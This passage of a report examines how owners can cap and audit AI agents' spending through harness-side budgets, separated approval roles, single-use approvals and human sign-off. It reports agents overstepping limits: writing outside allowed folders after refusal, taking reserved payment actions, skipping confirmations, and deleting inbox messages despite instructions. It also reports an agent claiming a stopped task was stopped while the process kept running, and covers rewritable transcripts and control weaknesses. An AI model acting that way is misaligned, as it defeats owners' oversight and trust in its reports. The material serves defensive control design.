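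The finding is narrower than it may sound, because the operating systems these agents run on do have limits, and an owner can put a whole agent inside a control group or a sandbox. But the owner cannot use these to divide the allowance between the tasks and helpers inside the agent. Operating systems also do not count tokens, although the supplier counts them for its bill.

The researchers also ran thirteen experiments on three coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Each run took place in a new container with no internet access. In some runs, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, which showed whether the harness would block an action regardless of what a model decided. In others, a real model chose what to do, and the researchers repeated each of these five times.

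All three agents write the transcript of their own activity, and Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite it when permission checks were turned off. When a session resumed, all three accepted an altered transcript as genuine in every run. An owner who calculated resource usage from these transcripts would be relying on a record that the agent could change.

Limits on one tool also did not apply to the others. In all five runs with a real model, Gemini CLI's agent completed a write outside its permitted folder, in four of them after its file tool had refused. When the researchers told Claude Code to stop a background task, it reported success while the underlying process kept running. If a harness closed a task's account based on that report, the process could keep using machine time that nobody was counting.

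Of the 116 verdicts, 84 rest on the researchers' analysis of documentation and design. Experiments tested 25 mechanisms, none of them among the six for resource accounting, and changed two verdicts from missing to present but weak. "Missing" means that the researchers found no counterpart, so a single documented quota could overturn such a verdict. The tests used one model and particular versions of products that change often, and five runs without an exception cannot show that a behavior always occurs. The transcript results don't depend much on sample size, though, because a program's permissions determine whether it can write to a file.

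### How L3M lends a budget

L3M, which Eisenach and colleagues published on September 30, 2026, is the most fully developed example of enforcement outside the agent. This is partly because its designers wrote it in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, so they could prove statements about the code that actually runs.

L3M gives each agent a grant, which lists its permissions, and a budget, which records how much fuel the agent has received and how much it has used. Each call to a model uses one unit of fuel. A person sets the first agent's grant and fuel, and every later agent gets its share from the agent that created it.

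The harness keeps both records where the agent never writes. When an agent starts, the harness creates a token for each permission in the grant. (These are unrelated to the tokens suppliers use for billing.) Any operation that uses files, the network or a model needs the matching token, which the agent cannot create. The file token covers only the agent's working folders, not the harness's. The model's list of tools also includes only those its tokens cover.

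In L3M, only the harness writes the log of what the agent did, including the supplier's token count for each reply. It stores an entry for each action before starting it. If the computer crashes between the two steps, the log may contain a call that never took place or whose result is unknown, and someone has to check with the supplier. If the harness started the action first, a crash could leave a call that took place but is missing from the log.

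Suppose a person gives a "planner" agent 1,000 units of fuel. The planner makes 150 calls, which leaves 850. It then asks for a builder with 300 units, a tester with 200 and a writer with 100. The harness adds these up, finds that 600 is less than 850, and makes the loans. The builder makes 40 calls and lends 120 and 80 units to two helpers of its own. The accounts now look like this:

| Agent | Received | Spent | Lent | Available |
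|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 1,000 | 150 | 600 | 250 |
| Builder | 300 | 40 | 200 | 60 |
| Tester | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Writer | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Builder's first helper | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Builder's second helper | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

The agents have spent 190 units between them and have 810 available, which makes 1,000. Creating five more agents has not created any fuel.

If the planner now asks for another agent with 300 units, the harness rejects the request because the planner has only 250. It doesn't reduce the loan to 250 or allow an overdraft. It also doesn't count the writer's 100 unused units, because the planner can no longer lend them. If the planner retires the writer, those units return to the planner, which then has 350, and the harness will accept the request.

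### The proof and its limits

The theorem about budgets covers the moment when an agent makes a batch of loans. Let L be the lender's original limit, a the amount it has available afterwards, and c₁ to cₙ the limits of the n agents it has just funded. L3M guarantees that

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ + a ≤ L

For the planner, 300 + 200 + 100 + 250 = 850, which is below 1,000 by the 150 units it had already spent. For the builder, 120 + 80 + 60 = 260, which is below 300. The proof covers every possible set of loans, so nobody has to trust the agents for this or test the harness on each set.

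Eisenach and colleagues proved this only for a single batch, so the total of 1,000 in the table comes from checking two batches in sequence. Over a longer run, the main risk is in how the harness returns units. If it restored each writer's full 100 units regardless of how many the writer had used, the planner could fund and retire ten writers in a row, get 1,000 calls from them, and still have as many units available as when it started. Nothing suggests that L3M makes this error, but the theorem does not rule it out.

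L3M excludes new grants made by a person from its theorem about permissions, not from its separate theorem about fuel. These grants still matter to resource accounting because they could include access to the budget.

The most dangerous such power is the unrestricted shell, a command line with no sandbox around it. An agent that has one can reach its own grant and L3M's register of agents and permissions with a single command, so the harness is no longer tamper-proof in Anderson's sense. Under the default settings, a second model reviews each unrestricted command, and if the reviewer and the agent still disagree, a person decides. Eisenach and colleagues describe this review as a policy, not a barrier, and exclude the unrestricted shell from their argument about confinement.

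Owners will feel some pressure to grant agents a shell. The researchers gave L3M 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, with three attempts at each. Agents solved 41.7 percent of the tasks with a shell and no review, but only 27.0 percent without a shell. Claude Code, with its permission checks turned off, solved 59.5 percent, although the researchers attribute much of that gap to L3M being untuned. Owners can instead grant L3M's sandboxed shell, which has no network access. An agent limited to that shell cannot write to the store that holds the budgets.

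Fuel is also an imperfect measure of cost. In the same tests, L3M with a shell and Claude Code each made about 53 model calls per successful attempt, but L3M used 7.70 million tokens for those calls, about 74 percent more than Claude Code's 4.43 million. An owner who pays by the token would need a second limit in tokens or dollars. If the owner sets no fuel limit, usage has no cap, and the owner will learn the cost from the supplier's bill.

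The theorems concern individual checks. The researchers argue, but have not proved, that these checks together protect the whole system. Their argument also assumes that a good deal of other software works correctly, including the Linux kernel, the Lean compiler and the supplier's interface. The list is short by the standards of commercial software, but these components contain far more code than the few lines that compare a price with a balance.

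### Session budgets in AgentCore Payments

AWS sells a simpler version of outside enforcement called AgentCore Payments, which lets agents pay small amounts for data, web pages and model calls. AWS released a preview in May 2026 and has since made the service generally available.

Every payment takes place within a session, which AWS's *Create a payment session* describes as a payment context with an expiry time and, optionally, a spending budget. Suppose a session lasts an hour and has a budget of $100, of which the agent has spent $88. The service would refuse a $15 payment, because the total would be $103, but it would accept a $12 payment. After the hour ends, it would refuse all payments.

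The check comes before the service signs the payment, so a refused payment never reaches the seller. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available*, the check runs in the infrastructure and always gives the same answer for the same figures. AWS justifies the check by citing two ordinary mistakes. An agent may take a seller's reply as permission to spend, or it may pay twice after an unexpected retry. The agent never sees the wallet's underlying credentials. The service uses them to obtain short-lived credentials, then uses those to instruct the wallet provider.

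AWS applies segregation of duties to the budget as well. Its *IAM roles for AgentCore payments* assigns session creation to one role and payments to another. The first role is explicitly denied permission to make payments. The second can read a session, including its budget, but cannot create one. AWS warns developers not to combine the roles, because the holder could get past any limit by opening a new session with a larger budget. In the example, an agent with both roles could open a second session after its $15 payment was refused and make the payment from there.

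A session budget limits spending in only one session at a time. If the program that opens sessions starts 30 of them in a week, each with a budget of $100, the agent can spend $3,000 without breaking any limit. An owner who wants a weekly cap of $500 has to make that program keep a running total. The budget is also optional, and if a developer leaves it out, the session is limited only by its expiry time and the money in the wallet.

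The separation also depends on who can take on each role. In AWS's example setup, both roles trust the whole AWS account, so other settings determine which people and programs can use them. If one agent can take on both roles, the separation is gone, even though the two policies still match AWS's recommendations. AWS also offers a skill, a packaged set of instructions, that lets an AI coding agent create the wallet connection and the session for the developer. This is convenient and need not be harmful, as long as the coding agent cannot also make the payments or control the agent that does. An owner can check this only by working out everything each agent can access or control.

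### Planning with a readable copy

One objection is that agents work badly if they don't know how much of their budget is left. A person with $20 plans a week's purchases differently from a person with $400, and an agent that first learns of its cap when a request is refused may already have wasted most of its money.

In *Budget-Aware Tool-Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied web-search agents with a fixed allowance of tool calls. Larger allowances soon stopped improving results because the agents took no account of how much remained. The researchers then added a small component that continually showed the agent its used and remaining budget, and the agents got better results for the same cost. A fuller version used the remaining budget to decide whether to pursue a promising lead or try a different one.

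The agents in that study needed to read the budget, but the method did not require them to change it. An owner can therefore meet the objection by giving the agent a readable copy of the account that the harness updates. The designs above already work this way. A program in a Linux control group can usually read how much memory the group is using, and AWS returns a session's remaining balance on request.

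An agent's copy of its balance can be wrong without endangering the limit. Suppose the purchasing agent keeps its balance in a notes file and mistakenly changes $20 to $2,000. It will make an unrealistic plan and request a $140 pump, but the harness will check the ledger, find $20, and refuse. Copies also go out of date. Two helpers may both read a shared balance of $100 and each request a $70 part. The harness has to check and deduct in a single step, so that the first request leaves $30 and the second fails. If it checked both requests before deducting either, it would approve both, spending $140 from a balance of $100.

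A readable balance helps most when the harness also explains why it refused a purchase. An agent told only that a purchase failed may try again. If the harness replies that the price is $140 and the balance is $20, the agent can look for a cheaper part or ask for more money.

### What outside enforcement costs

Oswal and Cadeddu built a system that approves or refuses agents' actions from outside, and they list its drawbacks. Every action waits for the check, each agent's program needs an additional component beside it to prove the agent's identity, and if the approval service breaks down, the agents can do nothing that requires approval. Oswal and Cadeddu work for a company that runs the system in private pilots. They report no measurements of its performance, so the size of these drawbacks remains unclear.

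The last of them forces a choice about whether the harness should refuse all purchases during an outage, which stops the laboratory's work, or allow them, which suspends the cap. A compromise is to lend small amounts in advance, much as L3M lends fuel. If a local part of the harness holds $50 of the agent's remaining balance, the agent can keep buying gloves while the ledger is down but can spend at most $50 in that time. This works only if the agent cannot write to the local part either.

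Oswal and Cadeddu found that agents tend to keep retrying after a refusal, where a person would read the error message and stop, so a log that adds a line for every attempt could grow without limit. Their system keeps a single line for each type of undefined action in each organization and updates it. A harness could record refused purchases the same way, with a count of the attempts, so that an agent stuck in a loop cannot fill the disk that holds the ledger.

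These practical drawbacks seem acceptable for an agent that spends real money. A more basic limitation is that the harness enforces only what it can calculate. It can stop the agent at $500 every week, provided that the meter records each purchase in time. It cannot determine whether the $140 pump was for the approved experiment, because the price and the balance would be the same either way. Eisenach and colleagues note the same limit in their theorems, which establish what a tool call can do but not whether the model should have made it. Someone still has to judge whether the purchase makes sense and whether to approve the next request for a higher cap.

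## The case for dividing the duties among several agents

The harness cannot judge whether the laboratory needs a $140 pump, but another agent might be able to. Supporters of divided duties would have the purchasing agent propose the pump and an approver compare the proposal with the plan for the experiment. An executor, which holds the card, pays only for what the approver accepted. Later, an auditor searches the ledger for purchases without an approval. The purchasing agent then cannot misuse the card or alter the ledger, and the other agents can catch its mistakes before money is spent.

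In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, independent researcher Qishuai Jing argues for dividing duties among several agents. A person can correct a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, but an agent's wrong action has already happened by the time anyone can correct it. Many defenses filter the text that reaches the model to catch planted instructions. Jing objects that an agent can attempt something harmful even when everything it read was genuine, for instance by reusing an old approval. Jing therefore argues that an agent's proposed actions should be checked before they are carried out.

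Microsoft gives similar advice in *Single agent or multiple agents*, part of its Cloud Adoption Framework, a guide for companies that use its cloud services. Microsoft says financial firms often need one agent to prepare transactions and another to validate them. A single agent with many jobs needs the permissions for all of them. Dividing the jobs among specialized agents limits the effect of a fault to what the faulty agent can use.

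The same guidance warns companies not to assume that separate roles require separate agents. One agent can often act as planner, reviewer and executor in turn, which avoids the delay, extra credentials and repeated context of each handoff. This may be enough for a second look at a draft, but it does little to protect a resource account, because an agent that is both buyer and approver can use the credentials of both. Swapping credentials whenever the agent changes roles would separate the duties only by session, which is too weak.

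### A second model or fixed code as the approver

The approver can be another model or ordinary code. A model can consider whether the pump suits the experiment, but it may answer differently the next time, and a persuasive request may sway it. Code gives the same answer to the same request, but it can check only what someone has written as a rule. Studies of agents at work suggest that owners should not leave the limits to models.

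*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 600 ordinary office tasks in which the user had reserved some actions for later approval. In one, the agents had to check pending payments to suppliers and prepare a batch, but pay nothing until the user agreed. Nobody attacked the agents or planted instructions. Agents working alone took a reserved action in 0.4 percent of tasks, averaged over five models. When supervisor agents divided the work and passed it down, the rate was 11.7 percent, and with three levels of supervisors it was 19.8 percent. The supervised groups also completed more tasks, 97.1 percent compared with about 86 percent for single agents.

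When a restriction was lost, it was usually the first time one agent described the task to another. Putting a strong model in charge did not prevent this. Groups led by GPT-5.6 Sol, with the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano doing the work, took reserved actions in 24.9 percent of tasks. When Sol filled every role, the rate was 1.0 percent. Sol's instructions to its workers omitted the restriction about as often, but unlike Nano, Sol as a worker mostly refrained from the reserved actions anyway.

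These groups divided the work but not the permissions. The agents that prepared the payment batch could also use the tool that paid it. If the owner had given that tool only to a separate executor that required the user's approval, a forgotten instruction could not have led to a supplier being paid.

The researchers also compared two ways of preserving the user's limits. The first derived rules from the original request, kept them outside the group, and checked every pending action against them. This reduced unauthorized actions for every set of models and blocked at most 3.5 percent of the calls the tasks required. The second passed the rules from agent to agent, and each agent could tighten but not loosen them. This eliminated unauthorized actions but blocked up to 54.5 percent of required calls, because supervisors restricted their workers far more than the user had. The laboratory's approver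 should therefore get the experiment's plan from the owner's records, not from the purchasing agent's summary.

Models may also skip a step that the design depends on. *Beyond Task Success* (Huang, Chua and Wang, 2026) tested 18 models in a payment system made up of several agents. Ten of the models sometimes paid without first returning to the user for confirmation, typically after a direct request such as "Process my payment". GPT-4.1 completed every payment correctly, yet its score implies that it skipped the confirmation in about four or five of 1,250 runs. An owner who checked only the results would not have noticed. An executor that refuses to pay without a recorded confirmation would prevent this, but the paper leaves this kind of enforcement to future work.

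### Jing's four roles

Jing built and tested a system with fixed code as the approver. A planner drafts an action, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it, or asks a person, with no answer counting as a refusal. An executor runs only what the gate has approved, after checking the approval again. An auditor reviews the ledger on a schedule and reports anything unresolved. The design is modeled on the government of imperial China, in which separate departments drafted, reviewed and carried out decisions. The whole system is 1,635 lines of Python and a policy file with 17 rules, so it divides duties between an agent and the software around it more than among several agents.

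The benchmark has 313 cases:

- 54 legitimate tasks
- 74 openly dangerous operations
- 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden action
- 31 attempts to change an action after approval or to misuse an approval
- 32 faults, such as a missing policy file, which show whether the system refuses to act when part of it breaks

The cases involve files and commands on a Windows computer. None tests a spending limit, so the ledger records decisions and actions instead of balances.

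Jing ran the benchmark on eight variants of the system, starting with one that carried out every command directly. The main measure is effective attack success, the share of disguised actions that the system permitted, out of the 117 that could have run. The table shows the five variants that are easiest to compare.

| Variant | Effective attack success | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0% |
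| Rules applied to the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full four-role design | 30.8% | 0% |
| Four roles, plus a check for changes after approval | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, plus a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

When the gate required a person's approval, Jing counted the action as permitted, assuming that an unsupervised agent would approve its own request. An owner whose staff answer these requests, and sometimes refuse them, should therefore get better results than those in the table. On a separate measure, even the last variant wrongly permitted 23.0 percent of dangerous operations. In the tests with faults, the system refused to act 87.5 percent of the time.

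The refusal rate in the last row was originally 20.4 percent, or 11 of the 54 legitimate tasks. Jing reviewed the refusals and found that five involved only reading, which the real sandbox would have allowed. The other six came from a mismatch between the gate and the sandbox, such as the gate allowing work in a temporary folder that the sandbox kept closed. The gate itself refused no legitimate task.

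For comparison, Jing asked Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra to act as their own gates, giving each the same instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged 150 cases five times, and 2,164 of the 2,250 calls produced a readable decision. The models permitted 78.1 percent of dangerous operations and 94.7 percent of disguised ones. Depending on the model, all five answers to a case agreed in only 48.7 to 71.3 percent of cases.

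These figures understate how well the models did, because they too count a request for approval as permission, even when the model was following instructions by asking. GPT-6 Astra never refused anything outright, so it scored 100 percent on dangerous operations, although it asked for approval in about a third of all its calls. The models also judged a smaller sample of cases than the gate did, and Jing treats the comparison as indicating only direction. The inconsistency between runs is the stronger argument against using a model as the only gate, since it doesn't depend on how Jing scored the answers.

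Model approvers also use resources. In this test they cost an average of $0.22 per decision, and the most expensive cost roughly 400 times as much as the cheapest, while the gate used no tokens. That average is trivial for a $140 pump, but an agent that needed approval for each model call could easily spend more on approvals than on the calls. The approver would also need a resource account.

### What the sandbox contributed

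The four roles without a sandbox let through 36 of the 117 disguised actions, and adding the sandbox cut that to nine. Jing warns against crediting the whole improvement to the four-role design. The gate was already blocking many of these actions before the sandbox was added, since even simple rules cut the share let through from 98.3 to 43.6 percent. Only the last variant had a sandbox, so the benchmark doesn't show how well one would work without the gate. The gate and the sandbox are both software outside the agent, and the results support outside enforcement at least as much as they support dividing the roles.

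The 7.7 percent figure comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing also ran 94 of the disguised actions against the real sandbox. Of the 66 runs that gave a usable result, five (7.6 percent) had an effect. The close match is partly luck, because none of these five was among the five the simulation had predicted. Turning the sandbox off allowed 45 more actions out of 88, which is good evidence that it blocks many actions. The sandbox was better at preventing writes outside the permitted folder than deletions, a weakness that would matter if the ledger were stored there.

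None of this tests whether dividing the duties would protect a resource account. Jing assumes that the agent is hostile and controls everything it sends, but cannot modify the gate, the policy file or the ledger. The study therefore assumes that the owner has already withheld permission to change them. If an agent could edit the policy file, it could add a rule allowing its own requests, and the gate would apply that rule.

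An accident during the experiments shows how important this assumption is. In an early run with the sandbox off, two test actions reached the live system and deleted a protected file. A separate check detected the change, and Jing restored the file and repeated the run without those actions.

Jing also leaves out collusion among agents. Collusion matters a great deal in the arrangement that supporters of several agents have in mind, where one model approves another's spending. It matters less when fixed code approves the spending, because code has no aims to share with the agent. Jing suggests adding a model to judge questions of context, while fixed rules would still decide anything they can express, but has not tested this.

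### Why an approval must fit one exact purchase

Jing's experiments are more informative about what an approval should contain. Suppose the laboratory requires approval for every purchase above $100, and the purchasing agent has $300 left. The agent files request 57 for one pump at $140, and the approver accepts it. The agent then changes the request to two pumps for $280, perhaps because a helper asked for a spare. The executor looks up request 57, finds an approval, and pays $280.

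The harness allows the payment because it is within the balance. The ledger and the card statement both show $280, but only the ledger has an approval attached. A reconciler who compares the amounts will find no discrepancy, although nobody approved the second pump.

To prevent this, the approval has to cover the exact contents of the request, including the supplier, item, quantity, amount and account. The approver can store a hash of these details, which the executor recalculates just before it pays. The request for $280 produces a different hash, so the executor refuses it and the agent has to ask again. A small change in the supplier's price would also cause a refusal, so the owner can have the approver accept a maximum, such as one pump for up to $150, and include that in the hash instead of the exact amount.

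Another solution is to store the approved request where the agent cannot reach it and carry out only that copy. Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) used this design in *Approve What, Exactly?* With it, the executor would still buy one pump for $140 even if the agent changed request 57 after approval. They also examined existing software for running agents. In four of the eight systems they could measure, the action that ran could differ from the one a person had approved.

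Jing's own system had this flaw at first. It checked whether an action's description had changed, but not whether the file to be run had. In two of seven tests, a swapped file deleted a decoy Jing had planted. After Jing added a check of the file's exact contents, no swapped file ran in any of the seven tests. In the benchmark, the check raised the share of attacks on approvals that were blocked from 61.3 to 90.3 percent. Eisenach and colleagues follow the same principle in L3M, where an approval specifies the exact bytes and nobody may both write and run them.

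The executor should do this check itself, even if the gate has already done it. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends that every service check the caller's role and permissions on each call, because a service that assumes an earlier check was enough becomes the weakest link.

An approval must also expire after one use. If the approval for the $140 pump remained valid, the agent could use it to buy a second pump the next day, and the hash would match. Jing's system originally blocked only 77.8 percent of attempts to reuse an approval, but it blocked all of them once the executor began marking each approval as used. Jing gave this job to the executor so that a failure in a later step could not leave a used approval valid.

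Marking approvals as used doesn't solve the whole problem, as *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains. Suppose the approval system gives the agent a single-use pass to buy the pump. The payment goes through, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent reasonably concludes that the payment failed and asks again. Because the old pass has been used, the system issues a new one for the same approval, and the laboratory pays $280 for two pumps. In 10,152 test runs with uncertain outcomes like this, agents frequently repeated the call.

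The approval system therefore needs a lasting record of each approval and how many uses it allows. In the design that Xu, Fan and colleagues propose, the system answers a repeated request with the existing record, and each retry carries the same reference number. A supplier that recognizes the number reports the first result instead of charging again. If the supplier ignores such numbers, the system can limit how many payments it approves but cannot guarantee a single charge. If the laboratory does want a second identical pump, a person has to confirm it separately.

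*Agenra* (2026), which describes a language for writing agents' permissions, has a stricter rule. Even a failed attempt uses up the approval and counts toward the agent's quota. This is simpler because nobody has to work out what happened to the first attempt, but the agent needs a new approval after every failure. *Agenra* also keeps the approval and quota checks separate, so approving a purchase does not override the limit. The laboratory needs both checks, since an approver who likes the pump may not know that only $20 is left.

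### When the ledger loses entries

Single-use approvals depend on a complete ledger, because an approval looks unused if the record of its use is missing. Jing found that records can disappear without any interference from an agent. The ledger recorded every step when components wrote to it one at a time, but it lost 9.66 percent of the records when two wrote at once, 21.93 percent with four writers, and 31.32 percent with eight. Twelve entries were also damaged, and the software that read the ledger skipped damaged lines without a warning.

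Accidentally losing ledger entries undermines a spending cap as effectively as falsifying them, because the missing amounts don't count toward the cap. The table applies Jing's loss rates to the laboratory's cap, assuming that the lost entries are of average size and that the harness relies only on the ledger.

| Simultaneous writers | Records lost | Actual spending when the ledger shows $500 |
|---|---|---|
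| 2 | 9.66% | about $553 |
| 4 | 21.93% | about $640 |
| 8 | 31.32% | about $728 |

Dividing the duties can make these losses worse, because more components write to the ledger and each action needs more entries. Jing's system records four steps for each action: the decision, the execution, the receipt and the closing of the case. If losses were independent, only about 67 percent of actions would keep all four entries when two components write to the ledger, and about 22 percent when eight do. The auditor would then find many payments without an approval and many approvals without a payment. Nearly all of these gaps would be accidental, but they would look the same as gaps left by an agent that had deleted entries on purpose.

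Jing fixed the losses by making each writer lock the file, write its entry in one step, and wait until the computer had saved it to disk. In tests with up to eight writers, each repeated five times, the ledger then lost no entries, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. A separate check now counts damaged lines so that someone learns of them.

A complete ledger also grows, and the executor has to search it to check whether an approval has been used. Finding the oldest entry among 50,000 took 676 milliseconds at first and 228 after Jing improved the search. A system that makes a few hundred decisions a day reaches that size in a month or two. An owner who archives old entries to save time has to keep the list of used approvals, or give every approval an expiry date, so that used approvals don't become valid again.

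Jing found four defects in the system: the lost records, the swapped files, the reusable approvals, and a programming error that made the gate always refuse some types of request. That error had made the system look stricter than it was. Reviewing the design had revealed none of the four defects, and Jing found them only by running the system.

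## The case for keeping people in the authorizing role

Auditors want to leave certain decisions with people mainly because whoever authorizes the use of a resource takes responsibility for it. A policy gate can block the purchase of the laboratory's $140 pump, and a second model can check whether the experiment needs it, but neither will have to explain a bad purchase to the laboratory's director. If a manager approves three pumps that nobody needed, the director can ask her why and take away her right to approve purchases. GRC Report, a governance and compliance publication, points out that nobody can discipline an agent or hold it liable. The owner can shut down a faulty agent, but a person still has to account for the money.

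GAO similarly holds that senior managers may assign responsibility for internal control to their staff, but that they still own the overall responsibilities of their position. By the same reasoning, a manager who gives an agent $500 a week to spend remains responsible for how the agent spends it. GAO also describes authorization by people acting within their authority as the principal means of ensuring that only valid transactions go ahead.

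### What accountants and lawyers advise

The most detailed professional guidance is COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*, published in February 2026. COSO is a joint committee of five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives, and GAO tries to keep its federal standards consistent with COSO's general framework. The guidance sorts AI systems into eight groups by what they do. The two most relevant here are systems that post transactions and agents that carry out multi-step workflows.

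For systems that post transactions, COSO tells companies to define posting authority by role and to separate permission to configure the system from the job of reviewing its work. In one example, an agent matches records and posts a match only if its confidence is above a tested threshold and no policy exception applies. Everything else goes to a queue for a person to review. Any change to the threshold needs approval from more than one party, a log entry and a sample check afterwards. COSO lists "threshold creep" as a risk, in which small changes gradually let the agent post more than anyone intended.

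Routing is a major risk with workflow agents. An agent that decides who handles the next step could send a purchase for approval to the employee who requested it, which would undo a separation the company had set up correctly. COSO recommends simulating changes to the routing rules before they take effect, having several parties approve them, and later auditing where the work went. It also treats a model and its settings like any other IT asset, with restricted access, segregated duties and documented approval of changes.

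COSO therefore doesn't expect a person to approve every posting. People set the rule, approve changes to it and handle exceptions. An owner would have to adapt the matching example before using it for a resource account, because the agent in that example both compares the records and posts the result, which combines reconciliation with record-keeping. This may be acceptable when the agent matches other people's orders and invoices, but an agent that did it for its own purchases could confirm its own mistakes.

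The guidance does not restate the established rules on segregation of duties in ERP systems, the software many companies use for purchasing, payments and accounts, but COSO notes that those rules "remain necessary". Their absence from the guidance doesn't mean that an agent with an ERP login may both add a supplier and pay it.

ICAEW's *Setting up an AI agent correctly part 2* (2026), from the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, recommends six safeguards:

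- access limited to what the agent needs
- a sandbox for introducing the agent
- a named person responsible for each agent
- backups on disconnected drives that the agent cannot access
- a kill switch outside the model's reasoning
- a procedure for escalating problems

The named person is responsible for the agent's performance, its access, the safeguards on that access, and everything it does. This makes it clear whom to ask when something goes wrong, but it also concentrates duties in one person. If she also approves the agent's requests for more money, nobody else will check whether she gave it too much access.

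Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, advise companies to distinguish an agent's system access from its authority. The harness would let the purchasing agent spend its full $500 a week on office chairs, but the agent has authority to buy only supplies for approved experiments. Companies usually set such limits in written instructions, which the lawyers recommend backing up with technical safeguards such as permissions, approval gates and logging. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites a case where instructions alone failed. A safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

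### Which decisions need a person

When the agent buys gloves from a regular supplier, what it can do closely matches what it is authorized to do, and the harness can approve the purchase. A person should decide when the decision would change what the agent can spend, whom it can pay, or what the owner accepts as a true record. The table applies this rule to the laboratory, where a payee is anyone the laboratory's card or bank account may pay.

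| Decision | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buy from an approved supplier within the cap | Harness | The cap limits the loss |
| Start a helper within the remaining balance | Harness | The group's total does not change |
| Suspend an agent | Any member of staff | It releases no money |
| Raise a cap | Named manager | It increases the possible loss |
| Open an account with a supplier | Named manager | The meter may not cover the new account |
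| Add a payee | Named manager | Money can then go to someone new |
| Write off a discrepancy | Named manager, on the reconciler's report | It ends the search for an explanation |

The amount of money involved is a poor guide to which decisions need a person. Adding a payee costs nothing at the time, just as opening Crundwell's secret account cost nothing. An agent that could write off a $9 discrepancy every week without a manager's review could hide $468 in a year.

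A person should also review some purchases that fall within the cap. Mondaq's *Managing Agentic AI In Real‑World Use* recommends "stop points", where a person reviews an action before the agent proceeds, for actions that could cost the company a lot, involve its customers or confidential data, or be difficult to reverse. A software subscription at $40 a month fits within a weekly cap of $500, but if it has a minimum term of three years, it commits the laboratory to $1,440.

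### One request from agent to ledger

Suppose that by Thursday the purchasing agent has spent $480 of its $500 weekly cap, including $140 for a pump on Monday. It now needs another pump at the same price, so it files a request to raise this week's cap to $620, with a one-sentence reason.

The request system adds information that the agent cannot edit: the cap and recent purchases from the ledger, the price from the supplier's quote, and the equipment list from the approved plan for the experiment. In the ledger, the manager notices Monday's pump, which the agent's sentence didn't mention. The plan calls for two pumps, so she approves the request. If it had called for one, she would have refused, however well the agent had written its reason.

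She approves it with her own login, which no agent can use. The approval can be used only once, for this pump, this week. The system records her name, the old and new caps, and the expiry date. The harness then calculates a balance of $620 − $480 = $140 and pays the supplier. The meter posts the purchase with the approval's number, bringing the balance to zero. The cap returns to $500 on Monday.

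At the end of the week, the reconciler finds $620 on both the card statement and the ledger, and checks that the manager approved the higher cap. The agent has had custody throughout but has made no entry and set no limit. The manager has changed one figure but has gained no power over the accounting software, where a change might need two people. If she had been away, the cap would have stayed at $500, and the agent would have had to wait or look for a cheaper pump.

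### How closely people look

The manager may have spent three minutes on this request. If a company had 20 agents each making 60 purchases a day, and a person had to approve every one, there would be 1,200 requests a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take 60 hours. The company would have to hire more approvers, make the agents wait, or accept much quicker decisions.

Quick decisions lead to approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic later reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approved 97 percent of permission requests from Claude Code, its coding agent. Most of these requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

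In a controlled study, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding task without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. They refused about 17 percent of these commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

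The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a manager spending her laboratory's money. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was replacing these requests with automated review. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that the fatigue is real but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about how well the replacement resists attacks.

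Yan, a researcher with no institutional or employer sponsorship, ran an experiment that is closer to ordinary spending. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task they had assigned. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse every action, and they approved 40 percent of those that went beyond the task. About a third let the agent buy a $25 airport lounge pass, and about the same share let it add $12 of travel insurance.

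This group spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. Some participants may have read the request and approved it because they wanted the insurance, not by oversight. The effect on a resource account is similar either way, because the agent proposed a purchase nobody had asked for and a person authorized it.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that participants had given up reviewing agents' work because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. The researchers caution that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. An owner who raised an agent's cap because staff always approved its requests could therefore be mistaking their fatigue for trust.

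An attentive approver can also fail if the request is uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request gave them too little information, usually because it showed a command without its effect on their files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

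A summary written by the agent creates a similar problem for a manager. If the request for the pump had contained only the agent's one sentence, she would not have known about Monday's purchase. COSO would call this reliance on AI, which it defines as management depending on an AI system's output as evidence that a control works. Its example is a manager who approves a posting after looking only at the AI's output. In another example, the person repeats the matching for all or a sample of the items, and COSO doesn't count this as reliance.

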